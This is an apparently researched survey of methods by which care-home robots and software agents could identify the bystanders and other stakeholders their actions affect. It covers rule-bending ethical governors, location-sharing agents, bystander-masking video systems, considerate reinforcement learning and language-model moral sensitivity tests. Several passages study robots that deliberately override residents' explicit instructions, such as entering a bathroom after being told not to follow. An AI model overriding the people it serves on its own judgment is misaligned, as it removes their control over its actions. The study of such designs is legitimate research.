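Interviews at this stage can reveal stakeholders whom a camera would miss. For *Design of Robotic Care*, Čaić, Holmlid and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 older adults, nine informal caregivers and seven professional ones. Participants used cards to map an older person's care network, first without a robot and then with one. One professional predicted that an older man would have less contact with his neighbour, the first person he turned to, because the robot would be more reliable. That neighbour has a stake in the decision to introduce the robot, even if he never comes near it. The cards also revealed interests that people did not admit to. Some professional caregivers said they had no fear of losing their jobs to robots, but they did not place the robot's card close to the older person.

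A category such as "residents" can also hide disagreements among its members. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, residents were generally willing to let a robot into their rooms. Some thought the robot need only knock before entering, while another wanted it to ask for permission. A designer who recorded only that residents value privacy would not know which behavior to build.

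A list of stakeholder categories is mainly useful for working out what kinds of people the robot should look for and what each kind might care about. Even a perfect list doesn't identify who is in the lounge today. It might include other residents who could end up on camera, but that category applies whether there are none in the room or twelve. The robot can't learn from the list whether the man who objected last week is there, or whether a woman in the room has just withdrawn her consent.

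### The rule-bending governor

The robot in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* makes its ethical judgments while it is running. Its ethical governor puts into practice a design that the same researchers outlined in *A Computational Architecture for a Pro-Social Rule Bending Agent* (2021). At every step of the simulation the robot proposes several actions, and the governor uses four components to decide which of them to recommend:

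1. The **rule checker** marks any action that would break one of three rules. The robot must stay out of a room if the resident has told it not to follow, must move away when the resident tells it to, and must not go to its charger while its battery is above 25 per cent.
2. The **utility module** scores each action for the resident's autonomy, the resident's well-being and the robot's own availability, which depends on its battery. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, disobeying one scores −0.7, and physically blocking the resident scores −1.
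3. The **expert case base** stores situations together with an expert's opinion on whether an action was acceptable, and the intention behind it. The governor looks up the three stored cases most similar to the present one. An experienced elder-care practitioner checked the contents.
4. The **character settings** express how much the robot should care about each value, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers set well-being to 9 and the other two values to 3.

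*A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, Ramanayake and Nallur's slides on their experiments, explains how these components fit together in a later robot. If the expert opinion contradicts a rule, the governor bends the rule when the scores are within the limits that the robot's character allows, and otherwise follows it.

The governor decides by a weighted vote of the three stored cases. Each case's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the present situation, up to a maximum of 5. Suppose the expert approved of going in for the nearest case, at a distance of 0.1, but disapproved for the other two, at distances of 0.5 and 0.8. The approval has a weight of 5 and the disapprovals have weights of 2 and 1.25, so the answer is to go in. This works only if the description of a case includes everything that matters. If it left out bystanders, a call in an empty lounge and a call in a full one could look identical,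 and the governor would apply the expert's opinion about the empty lounge to the full one with the maximum weight.

The score for well-being depends on how long the resident has been out of sight:

$$W = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,k\,(T - (\bar{T} + \sigma))}} - 1$$

Here $T$ is the time since the robot last saw the resident, and $\bar{T}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the length of visits to that room. $k$ controls how steeply the score falls and is larger for a resident who has had more emergencies. Bathroom visits last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five, so the score starts near 1, reaches zero after 15 minutes and then falls towards −1.

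This explains the timing in the bathroom simulation, where the rule-bending robot entered at step 43 and the utilitarian robot at step 271. The step count starts before the resident reaches the bathroom, so step 43 is about 15 minutes into the visit. The resident who was merely slow stayed 20 minutes, so the rule-bending robot intruded about five minutes before that visit would have ended.

The utilitarian robot waits so long because of the scores its designers chose. If it stays outside, it scores 1 for autonomy plus $W$ for well-being. If it goes in, it scores −0.7 for disobeying and a fixed 0.7 for checking on the resident, for a total of zero. Its availability is the same either way. The robot therefore stays outside as long as $1 + W$ is above zero, which means until $W$ has fallen almost to −1. If disobeying had scored −0.6 instead of −0.7, the robot would have gone in as soon as $W$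 dropped below −0.9, much earlier.

The comparison also gave the rule-bending robot an advantage, because its character settings put well-being first, while the utilitarian robot weighted well-being and autonomy equally. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against utilitarian robots in general, but it does show that expert cases can make up for a badly tuned formula. With the resident who had a history of emergencies, the rule-bending robot entered at step 23, only about five minutes into the visit. The well-being score for staying outside was still positive then, so the decision to enter probably came from the case base. The utilitarian robot, which had no case base, waited until step 82.

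The governor sometimes overrides the experts' advice. In a run with a nearly empty battery, the case base recommended charging from step 13, but the governor overrode it and the robot stayed near the resident until step 26. After charging, it checked on the resident again. The utilitarian robot left for its charger at the first step.

All of these runs have one resident, who lives alone, so the researchers supplied the stakeholder set when they wrote the scenario. The utility module can calculate scores for each stakeholder, so in principle it could handle a lounge, but something else would have to identify the stakeholders. It also has no score for privacy, which is the main thing the people in a lounge stand to lose. The simulated robot sees only three squares in any direction on a 13-by-13 grid. It would not detect another resident sitting four squares away, although in a real lounge that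 resident might hear every word of a call.

### Did the group ever simulate the telepresence robot?

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) next built a system for cases in which a resident ignores a reminder to take a medicine. The robot can record the fact, remind the resident again or alert a care worker. The researchers varied how much the medicine mattered, from a painkiller to insulin, and whether the resident had already missed two doses. They ran the resulting six cases with four characters for the robot, such as one that gave autonomy high priority and avoided risk. Two ethicists rated the robot's behaviour and reacted positively overall, but one found it unacceptable for the robot to keep repeating the reminder.

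There is again only one resident, and leaving out other people matters more this time. Alerting the care worker can protect the resident's well-being, but it counts as disobeying the resident and so lowers the score for autonomy. The calculation includes only these two values, not the care worker's time or the patient she might have to leave. The robot can therefore call her for a missed painkiller without counting any loss to anyone but the resident. *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* had warned about this burden on care workers and their other patients.

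The group later simulated a telepresence robot with seven character profiles, compared with three for the monitoring robot and four for the medication robot, according to the slides. Across the three robots, changing the character could change the behaviour a great deal. The slides include no separate results for telepresence and no list of the people the simulated robot considered. Ramanayake's own list of publications, whose latest entry dates from 2024, includes no paper on the telepresence simulation. It is therefore unclear whether the robot ever had to deal with a lounge full of people, and nothing in the slides suggests that it had to find out for itself who was there.

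Other results in the slides bear on whether such a robot could learn to do so. The governor handled unfamiliar scenarios better as its case base grew, but it had limited success in applying lessons from one dilemma to another. Cases about bathrooms and pills may therefore help little with a video call. The researchers also had care workers and older adults judge robots that a person was secretly controlling. On average, trust rose significantly more for the rule-bending robots. That result is encouraging for rule-bending, but it does not test whether the robots took the right people into account when they bent the rules.

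Other recent work on robot ethics also specifies in advance who is affected. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes a robot that must decide whether to open the curtains for a distressed user. It estimates the level of distress and balances the user's privacy against the user's wishes and health. The dilemma includes only the user, though open curtains would also expose a roommate if the user shared a bedroom. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which tests robots run by language models, a nursing-home robot must choose between a group therapy session for three residents with dementia and a special session for one. The robot already knows which residents are affected and has to decide who matters more.

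*LUDIUS* comes closer to the lounge case because its household robots have to treat people differently according to their roles. A robot should let in a friend whom the residents are expecting, but should not give a delivery person a tour of the house. It must also keep a resident's secret from the person who isn't supposed to know, even when the resident who confided it is elsewhere. The scenario supplies the people and the house rules, and the robot has to work out what the rules imply for each person.

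### Personal agents that model the people nearby

Deciding whether a phone should ring is a simpler version of the robot's problem. A phone that rings aloud in a meeting serves its owner and the caller but disturbs everyone else. *Arnor* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2017), from a research group at North Carolina State University, presents a method for developing software agents that take those other people into account. Its example is a program that chooses whether Alice's phone should ring, vibrate or stay silent. Alice is the primary stakeholder, because the agent acts for her. The secondary stakeholders are her friend Bob, who is calling, and her coworkers Charlie and Dave, who are sitting near her.

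The developer draws up the list in advance, but mostly in terms of roles. Charlie is a "neighbour" when he is in the meeting with Alice and a "caller" when he phones her, and "strangers in the vicinity" covers people in a theatre whose names nobody will ever know. The developer then works through four steps:

1. List the stakeholders, their goals, and the actions that serve those goals. Alice wants people to be able to reach her, and her neighbours want peace and quiet.
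2. Describe the contexts in which the goals conflict, such as a meeting.
3. Write down the norms, each of which records who owes what to whom and under what conditions. Alice owes her coworkers a silent or vibrating phone during meetings.
4. Model how people react when she keeps or breaks a norm, so that the agent can adapt. A coworker might scowl if her phone rings.

This improves on a list that only names groups, because the norms link each role to a context and a specific duty. The agent can apply the duty to anyone who fills the role. For the lounge, a developer could write that the caller must warn every resident in view before the camera comes on. The robot would then need only to detect residents, without knowing anything about them individually.

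In a test of Arnor, 30 graduate students in computer science spent six weeks building ringer agents, using either Arnor or an older method called Xipho. The Arnor group needed 13.3 hours on average, compared with 17.7 for the Xipho group, and found the work easier. But the two groups' models did not differ significantly in quality, meaning how completely and correctly they captured the agent's requirements. Arnor requires developers to list people who have no goals of their own in using the phone, but the experiment gives no sign that this made the models more complete.

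The researchers then ran the students' agents in simulated meetings. In one scenario, several people started in the room and all but two later left, a kind of change that a robot in a lounge would face constantly. The Arnor agents drew a smaller share of negative reactions than the Xipho agents in this scenario and in two of the other three. In the fourth, where people gradually stopped minding a loud phone, the Arnor agents took slightly longer to adapt and drew a slightly larger share. Both groups complied with norms to a similar degree.

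Learning from reactions has a weakness in a care home. A coworker who scowls corrects the agent even if the developer forgot about him, but a woman who is asleep or a man who hasn't noticed that he is on camera gives it no reaction to learn from. A robot that learned this way would become more considerate towards residents who complain and might learn that it can safely disturb the rest.

Sometimes the agent has a good reason to annoy the neighbours. If Bob has had a car accident, his agent can tell Alice's that the call is urgent, and hers can let the phone ring and explain why to Charlie and Dave. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tests this idea in simulations of a later system called Poros. Agents that broke a norm shared selected parts of their context with the others. This helped the agents learn the norms better with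 fewer sanctions and meet their own goals more often. The benefit held in societies of pragmatic, considerate and selfish agents.

A telepresence robot could likewise tell the people in the lounge why it is placing a call there. However, saying "Mrs Byrne is very upset and needs her daughter" would reveal something she may not want her neighbours to know. An explanation that helps the bystanders can affect the receiver, so the robot has to treat it as another action with its own stakeholders.

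### Choosing fairly among people the agent knows about

In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) turn from phone calls to an app that shares its user's location. In their example, a student called Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank has promised to keep his mother, Grace, informed of where he is, and he enjoys sharing his location publicly. But Harold does not want the public to know where he is, and a public post about their meeting would reveal it. The man sitting behind the receiver in the lounge has the same problem, because a camera pointed at her also shows him.

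The agent knows how strongly Frank and Harold each care about pleasure, privacy, recognition and security, and how well each sharing option serves those values. For an option $a$ and a value $v$ held by one of them, it calculates a weighted shortfall:

$$d_v(a) = w_v\,\frac{f_v^{\max} - f_v(a)}{f_v^{\max} - f_v^{\min}}$$

The weight $w_v$ says how much that person cares about the value, $f_v(a)$ is how well the option serves it, and $f_v^{\max}$ and $f_v^{\min}$ are the best and worst that any option achieves. If all the options serve the value equally well, the shortfall is zero. The agent then adds up all the shortfalls to get a total $S$, and finds the largest single one, $R$. It rescales both to run from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and combines them:

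$$Q = k\,S_{\text{scaled}} + (1-k)\,R_{\text{scaled}}$$

The option with the lowest $Q$ wins, provided that it is clearly ahead of the next one or also has the lowest $S$ and $R$. The number $k$, which is 0.5 in the example, sets the balance between the group's total and the worst-off individual. The last column shows $Q$ if the agent does not know that Harold is there.

| Option | Total shortfall $S$ | Largest shortfall $R$ | $Q$ | $Q$ without Harold |
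|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Share with common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Share only with Grace | 5 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total, but it leaves Harold with a shortfall of 4 on privacy, the value he cares about most. The agent therefore shares only with Grace, as it would for any $k$ below 0.75. If Harold is left off the list, the formula's term for the worst-off person can't protect him, and sharing with everyone becomes the best option while sharing only with Grace becomes the worst.

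The formula can also fail to count losses to people it includes. Because $R$ is the largest shortfall on a single value, someone who loses a moderate amount on each of four values could be worse off overall than Harold without affecting $R$.

To measure the effects on a whole society, the researchers surveyed 58 university students about their attitudes to privacy and used the answers to simulate 580 app users. These simulated users moved among eight kinds of place, including a library, an airport and a drug rehabilitation centre. The table compares Elessar with three simpler ways of choosing whom to share a location with. Higher numbers are better in every column, and a higher fairness score means a smaller gap between the best-off and worst-off users.

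| How the agent chooses | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user's preferences only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Most popular option | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Compared with an agent that served only its primary user, Elessar halved the worst loss and slightly raised the average, so considering other people did not leave users as a whole worse off. Always choosing the most restrictive option did worst on all three measures, probably because some people badly wanted to share their location, for instance during a hurricane. A care home that banned every call with a third person in view might get similarly poor results. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, choosing the most popular option gave a marginally better average than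 Elessar (1.387 against 1.383), although its worst outcome was still lower than Elessar's.

More recent work by the same group of researchers refines the choice by combining several ethical principles, because any one of them can give unintuitive results on its own (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025, *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*).

Elessar's agents start with information that a telepresence robot would have to find. Everyone in the simulation uses the app, so no one is unknown to the system. The researchers set each person's preferences in advance from the survey and explicitly leave aside how an agent would sense where it is and who is present. In the lounge, the robot would have to detect the man behind the receiver, work out that the camera will show him, and find out whether he minds.

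## Can a machine work out whom its action will affect?

Unlike Elessar's agents, a robot in a lounge has to make its own list of people to consider. The job divides into four steps:

1. Find the people who are present, or whom the action could reach in some other way.
2. Predict what each of the robot's options would do to each of them.
3. Estimate what each person cares about, and so how much those effects matter.
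4. Keep everyone whom at least one option affects beyond a threshold θ, or who holds a claim that an option would infringe.

In pseudocode:

```
people = everyone the robot detects or can infer
stakeholders = empty set
for each option a:
    for each person i in people:
        effects = predict(a, i)
        benefit, harm = evaluate(effects, what i cares about)
        if benefit > θ or harm > θ or a infringes a claim of i:
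            add i to stakeholders
```

Suppose the robot is about to call a resident's daughter from the lounge. A man sits across the table, two friends are playing cards behind the robot, and a woman in the corridor is about to walk in. The daughter's husband is sitting next to her, out of view of her camera. The first step probably finds the man and may pick up the friends' voices, but it misses the woman and the husband. The second step fails if the robot can predict what its camera will show but not how far its loudspeaker will carry, because the friends then seem unaffected. At the third step, the robot may have the man's objection to video on file but nothing about the friends. The fourth step leaves someone out entirely if a slightly wrong estimate puts them below the threshold.

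These errors compound. If each of the four steps handled each person correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the robot would correctly identify any one stakeholder about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). With 12 stakeholders, it would have a complete list in about 9 per cent of its calls.

### Finding the people

The first step is simpler in photographs. Hasan, Crandall and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks*, trained software to distinguish a photo's subjects from bystanders using only the image. They defined a subject as someone important to the meaning of the photo, and a bystander as someone who is not, such as a person who happened to be in view.

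In the study, 387 participants labeled people in photos, with at least three participants judging each person. They also rated whether the person was posing, whether the photographer meant to capture them, and whether a similar-looking stranger could take their place without changing the purpose of the photo. The best classifier first estimated these three qualities from posture, facial expression and other visual features, then combined the estimates with the person's size in the picture.

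This classifier was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model that used only a person's size, their position and the number of people, and 60 per cent for always answering "subject". Accuracy on photos from a different collection was 84.3 per cent. Much of the remaining error reflects real ambiguity, since all the raters agreed on only about a third of the people. A separately trained model reached 93 per cent on that group.

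These figures measure how well the software sorts people, which matters less for the robot than finding them. Someone had already drawn a box around each person, so the software didn't have to find anyone. Hasan and colleagues expect automatic detection to make little difference, since computer vision finds people almost as well as humans do. The robot hardly needs to sort people, because the call is for a known person, and a friend who waves at the daughter is as much a stakeholder as the man who ignores her. Sorting matters more if the robot has to decide whose face to blur. It might then mistake a resident with dementia for a willing subject because she smiles towards a screen she doesn't understand.

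*BystandAR* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) works on live video from an augmented-reality headset, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. It classifies people by the wearer's attention to them instead of by their appearance. It treats every face as a bystander's at first and masks it. It reclassifies a face as a subject's once the wearer has looked at it for at least 25 per cent of the time since detection, or for 15 per cent while also speaking.

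In tests with 16 participants, BystandAR masked 98.14 per cent of bystanders' faces and left the intended person visible in 96.27 per cent of frames. Its cautious default helped most when the wearer was not talking to anyone. An older method, which judged people by cues such as where they were looking, mistook a lone bystander for a subject in every frame, while BystandAR never did.

Even at a rate of 98 per cent, each bystander's face would be visible for about 11 seconds in total over a ten-minute call. The rate also covers only faces that software could detect, so it excludes a man with his back to the camera. The system looked for faces in every eighth frame, and the researchers calculated that a face moving at about one metre per second, a slow walking pace, could escape its mask. Movement accounted for about half of the exposed faces. The face detector was also unreliable for people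 wearing headsets, and it might have similar trouble with a resident wearing an oxygen mask.

Camera glasses raise the same problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines the privacy tensions between wearers and the people nearby, and explores protections that adapt to context. A robot in a lounge would also need to adapt, because a mask that suits the man across the table would be wrong for the friend who wants to wave.

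### People a camera cannot see

Better image recognition won't help the robot detect people who are out of view. The robot could estimate how loud the call will be at each chair, but a bedridden resident on the other side of a thin wall may hear it too. Its microphones can detect someone talking behind it, but not someone sitting there silently. The home's timetable may be more useful than any sensor for predicting who is about to arrive. For example, a dining room that is empty ten minutes before lunch is a poor place for a private conversation because residents will soon come in to eat.

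The simplest way to find people off camera at the caller's end, such as the husband, is to ask the daughter whether anyone is with her. She may forget to mention the child doing homework in the next room, but she still knows far more than the robot about who is nearby.

The robot can't identify some of the people affected until it has predicted what its action will do. For example, it has no reason to consider the resident upstairs until it predicts that its request for help will keep a care worker busy. The pseudocode above goes from people to effects only once. A better version would return to the first step after each prediction, check whom the new effects could reach, and stop when the effects on anyone left to add would be negligible.

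### Observing people in order to protect them

The robot must detect a bystander before it can hide them from the caller. BystandAR detects and tracks every face in view so that it can mask most of them. Corbett and colleagues reduce the privacy risk by doing all the processing on the headset, so that other applications receive only the masked images.

Other systems, such as *Cardea* (2016), require people who worry about cameras to register with a server and state their privacy preferences. When another user takes a picture, the server recognises the registered people in it, looks up their preferences, and removes whatever would identify them. People must therefore let a computer recognise them to be protected, even if that recognition is what they object to, and anyone who never registers gets no protection.

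How much the robot needs to observe depends on the step. It can count the people in a lounge from little more than their outlines, but it has to identify the man across the table to find out that he objected to video last week. A home could avoid some of this identification by letting the robot recognise only the receiver, with her agreement, and mask everybody else. The man could then stay off the screen without identifying himself, although the call could still disturb him.

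### Predicting what each option does

One way to predict effects is to run a simulation inside the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield published such a design in 2018, inspired by a theory that thinking consists partly of simulating actions and their results. As Ramanayake and colleagues describe it, a simulation engine predicts the consequences of each possible action, and the robot then uses a utilitarian calculation to pick the best one. The calculation draws on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival.

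In the lounge, such an engine could compare a call from the table with one from beside the window or in the bedroom. Given a map of the room, it could calculate which chairs the camera will show. But it can predict effects only on the people in its model. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every model of a complex setting leaves something out, so an agent's actions may have harmful consequences that its model did not predict. More realistic acoustics would improve the prediction for the two card players, but the engine still could not predict the effect on the woman in the corridor, because she is not in the model.

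AI safety researchers call such unintended consequences side effects. In a standard example, a robot breaks a vase because it is on the shortest path and the robot's objective doesn't mention it. Some proposed remedies don't require a list of the people affected. They penalise the agent for reducing its own ability to do other things later, so it incurs a penalty for breaking the vase, whoever owns it. These remedies work badly for privacy, because after showing the man to the daughter, the robot can still do everything it could do before and so incurs no penalty.

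Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count the effects on others instead. They work with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and they add other people's future welfare to the agent's reward:

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

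Here the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and ends up in state $s'$, which is terminal if its task is over. Its ordinary reward is $r_1$. Each value function $V$ gives the total reward somebody else can expect from then on, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right function. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The two "caring coefficients", $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others.

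The researchers tested the idea in a simple simulated factory where two agents each have to build a box and there is only one key. In one experiment both agents act at the same time, so the first agent receives a share of the second's reward at every step, not just at the end. The first agent still counts its own reward in full, with a weight of 1.

| Weight on the other agent ($\alpha_2$) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
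|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives the second little or no weight, it leaves with the key and the second can never finish. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the second 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once the weight $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. If $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second go first. It then loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so the total does not improve.

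This result is encouraging for step two, because a very small amount of concern was enough to prevent most of the harm. But leaving someone off the list has the same effect as setting their coefficient to zero, and the largest loss in the table is at that end.

Greater concern for one person can also make someone else worse off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) reuses another example, in which Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives her no weight tramples them, and one with a coefficient of 1 walks around them. An agent with a coefficient of 10 gives up 50 points to put up a fence, and Bob then has to take the long way round.

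In its most general form, the method needs only the probabilities $P(V)$, so the agent does not have to know how many others there are. A designer could specify a 20 per cent chance that somebody within earshot strongly dislikes hearing other people's calls, and the robot would then allow for people it had failed to detect. But the designer must have thought of that dislike beforehand. Alamdari and colleagues say they have not tackled how to obtain realistic probabilities, though they suggest observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as sources.

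The formula also determines whom the agent protects. In one illustration, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. If the agent maximises the others' average welfare, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it counts losses but not gains, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others. A care home would face the same choice in deciding where a shared robot should park after a call.

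The formula above suits parking better than calling because it depends only on the state the agent leaves behind. The man across the table suffers the intrusion during the call and may be no worse off once it ends. The version for simultaneous action would include him. An agent can also put off a penalty that comes at the end of its task by never finishing, so a robot might learn not to hang up. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the agent is penalized for every step, later rewards count in full, and the agent has a way to guarantee that it finishes.

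An agent can also protect other people's ability to do things without estimating how much they would enjoy doing them. The 2024 paper proposes rewarding an agent for leaving others still able to start tasks they may want to carry out. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues likewise define side effects by how they change other agents' ability to act, and compute plans that minimise them. A robot designed this way would avoid parking in the lounge doorway, but it would protect the card players' privacy only if its designer had listed "have a private conversation" among the things people do there.

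### Testing effects before the robot arrives

Designers can also simulate a whole care home in advance. In *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023), Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues modelled a smartwatch that notices when residents with dementia are lost, prompts them with directions, and calls a nurse if the prompts fail. They used the floor plan of a real nursing home and took the probability of a wrong turn from a study of eight people with mild to moderate dementia. Over 1,809 runs, they varied the number of failed prompts before the watch called a nurse.

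The researchers first measured safety by the share of time a resident spent disoriented. This counted a disoriented resident as unsafe even with a nurse walking beside them, so calling a nurse at once wrongly appeared less safe than waiting for five failed prompts. When the researchers counted only disoriented time without a nurse, calling at once came out safer, but it also left nurses less time for other care.

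The mistake would have been hard to spot in a robot already at work, because the formula looked reasonable until the researchers saw its results. A similar simulation of the lounge could show how often each camera position exposes someone, or when people usually walk in. The robot could then use those figures as a rough guide to people it cannot see.

However, Schicktanz and colleagues decided in advance which people and values to include. When a resident waits longer because a nurse is busy, their model records only a reduction in the nurse's free time and omits the resident's own loss. They accept that the model is too simple to decide how a real watch should be designed, and that residents' preferences will change as their dementia progresses.

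### Changes in what people know

A video call may harm someone without moving anything in the lounge, because the daughter can learn something new from it. She might recognise her old headmaster at the next table and discover that he lives in a care home.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, use the term "epistemic side effects" for unintended changes in what others know or believe. Their later paper, *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), opens with the example of someone who sees you pick up your car keys and infers that you are going out. Klassen and colleagues show how to extend an existing method for avoiding physical side effects so that it also avoids some epistemic ones in certain cases.

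In the lounge case, the robot has to keep track of two people for each such effect: the daughter, whose belief changes, and the headmaster, whom the belief is about and who has the most to lose. A robot that checked only whether its actions left people misinformed would find nothing wrong, because what the daughter learned is true.

Measures that protect privacy can also reveal private information. If the robot blurs one man's face, the daughter may guess that he complained. If it takes residents to their bedrooms only for bad news, everyone in the lounge will soon know why it is leading someone away. Moving every call to a bedroom would hide the reason, but residents would have to leave the lounge even for a trivial chat.

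A call can also create false beliefs. A resident with dementia who hears the daughter's voice may think she has come to visit, and go looking for her after the call. To predict this, the robot needs a model of how that resident interprets a voice from a screen, and her reaction may vary from day to day.

### Estimating what people care about

An agent with no information about a person can start by estimating how it would fare in that person's place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) presents a learning agent that does this. It predicts the reward it would receive if it swapped positions with another agent, uses that as an estimate of what the other agent would gain or lose, and gives the estimate some weight in its decisions.

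Imagining itself in a person's place helps a robot work out what that person wants to the extent that both want the same things. A robot that loses time whenever somebody blocks its way could infer that people dislike it when the robot blocks theirs. But nothing in its reward corresponds to embarrassment, so it would conclude that a man who is embarrassed to be on screen doesn't mind. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines imagination with theory of mind, the ability to attribute separate beliefs and wants to others. In principle that works better, because it allows for people who care about things the robot does not.

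The robot could also infer people's values from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. If the man turns his chair away whenever the robot arrives, he probably dislikes the camera. But like the Arnor phone agents, the robot would learn nothing about residents who do not react. If the home has asked residents directly, their answers are usually better evidence than either method provides, although consent given for one situation may not cover another.

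Comparing preferences between people is even harder. Alamdari and colleagues point out that agents may measure their rewards on very different scales, and that the right coefficients to correct for this are difficult to find. If the robot judges the strength of a preference by how forcefully someone expresses it, it will give more weight to a resident who shouts about minor problems than to one who puts up with serious ones.

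### Applying the threshold

The last step is sensitive to errors in every earlier step. In the earlier example, the man who only heard the call had an expected loss of 0.18, above a threshold of 0.1. Suppose the robot's estimates scatter around the true values in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Counting losses alone, the robot would leave him out 34 per cent of the time, and 31 per cent of the time it would include someone whom the call did not affect.

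Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduces the first error to 26 per cent but raises the second to 40 per cent. Halving the scatter in the estimates while keeping the threshold at 0.1 reduces both errors, to 21 and 16 per cent. Better predictions therefore help more than tuning the threshold, though neither helps a person whom the first step missed.

### Which methods need the list in advance

Most of these methods begin with information about people that the robot in the lounge would have to discover.

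| Method | What it works out | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier (Hasan and colleagues) | Who is a subject and who is a bystander | A box around each person |
| BystandAR (Corbett and colleagues) | Which faces to mask | Faces that the camera can see |
| Consequence simulation (Vanderelst and Winfield) | What each action would lead to | A model that contains the people |
| Considerate learning (Alamdari and colleagues) | How to act with others' welfare in mind | Probabilities for what others value |
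| Empathic learning (*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*) | How an action affects another agent | The other agent, and rewards in common |
| Nursing-home simulation (Schicktanz and colleagues) | How policies trade one value against another | The people, their behaviour and their values |

Only BystandAR detects people itself as it runs, and it does not predict how an action will affect them. The methods that predict effects take the people, or at least their values, as given. An engineer could connect the two by passing each detected person to a simulation, but the result would still omit the resident upstairs, whom no sensor in the lounge can detect. None of the systems in the table carries out all four steps on a working robot, so the research on finding relevant stakeholders that Ramanayake and colleagues called for remains largely undone in this work. They accept that a complete list may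 be impossible in larger settings, and note that people under time pressure also consider only a few of those involved. However, a nurse in a hurry usually knows without looking that somebody upstairs may be waiting, and the robot would need a source of such background knowledge, perhaps a language model.

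## Do language models recognise affected people and act accordingly?

A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and many AI agents use one to decide what to do next. The training text includes plenty about care homes, so the model may supply background knowledge that a camera can't. A robot could send the model a description of the lounge and prompt it to list the people the call might affect.

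The robot has to both recognise who its action affects and let that guide what it does. A model might name the man across the table when asked, but still place the call with the camera pointing at him. Or it might turn the camera away because of a house rule, without having noticed him. Tests of noticing mostly ask a model questions about a written case, while tests of acting give it a choice or a task and record what it does.

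### Noticing what matters in a written case

Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of moral reasoning require little of it. A typical test case leaves out irrelevant details, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and presents the story as a dilemma. For example, a case that begins "A robot films a man who has refused to appear on video" already identifies the man as a stakeholder.

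They ran two experiments to see how much this help matters. One used 12 cases from earlier research. The other used 12 new cases based on everyday stories, with the loaded language removed and the relevant features mixed in with irrelevant details. Six language models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgment and identified what other information would be useful. In each experiment, almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers.

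The comparisons give each model a score $\beta$ relative to the lay people. The chance that an assessor prefers the model's list of features to a lay person's is $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. The table shows this chance wherever the difference was statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
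| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the new cases, three of the six models were worse than lay people at finding the relevant features, and two of those three were also worse at weighing them. No model differed clearly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The weakness was therefore mainly in the early steps of finding and weighing features, which a robot in a lounge has to carry out.

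The gaps are modest, though. Assessors would still prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list about four times in ten. The researchers also picked the best of several lay answers for each case, so the models were compared with a good human answer. The second experiment added professional philosophers, who did no better than the lay people.

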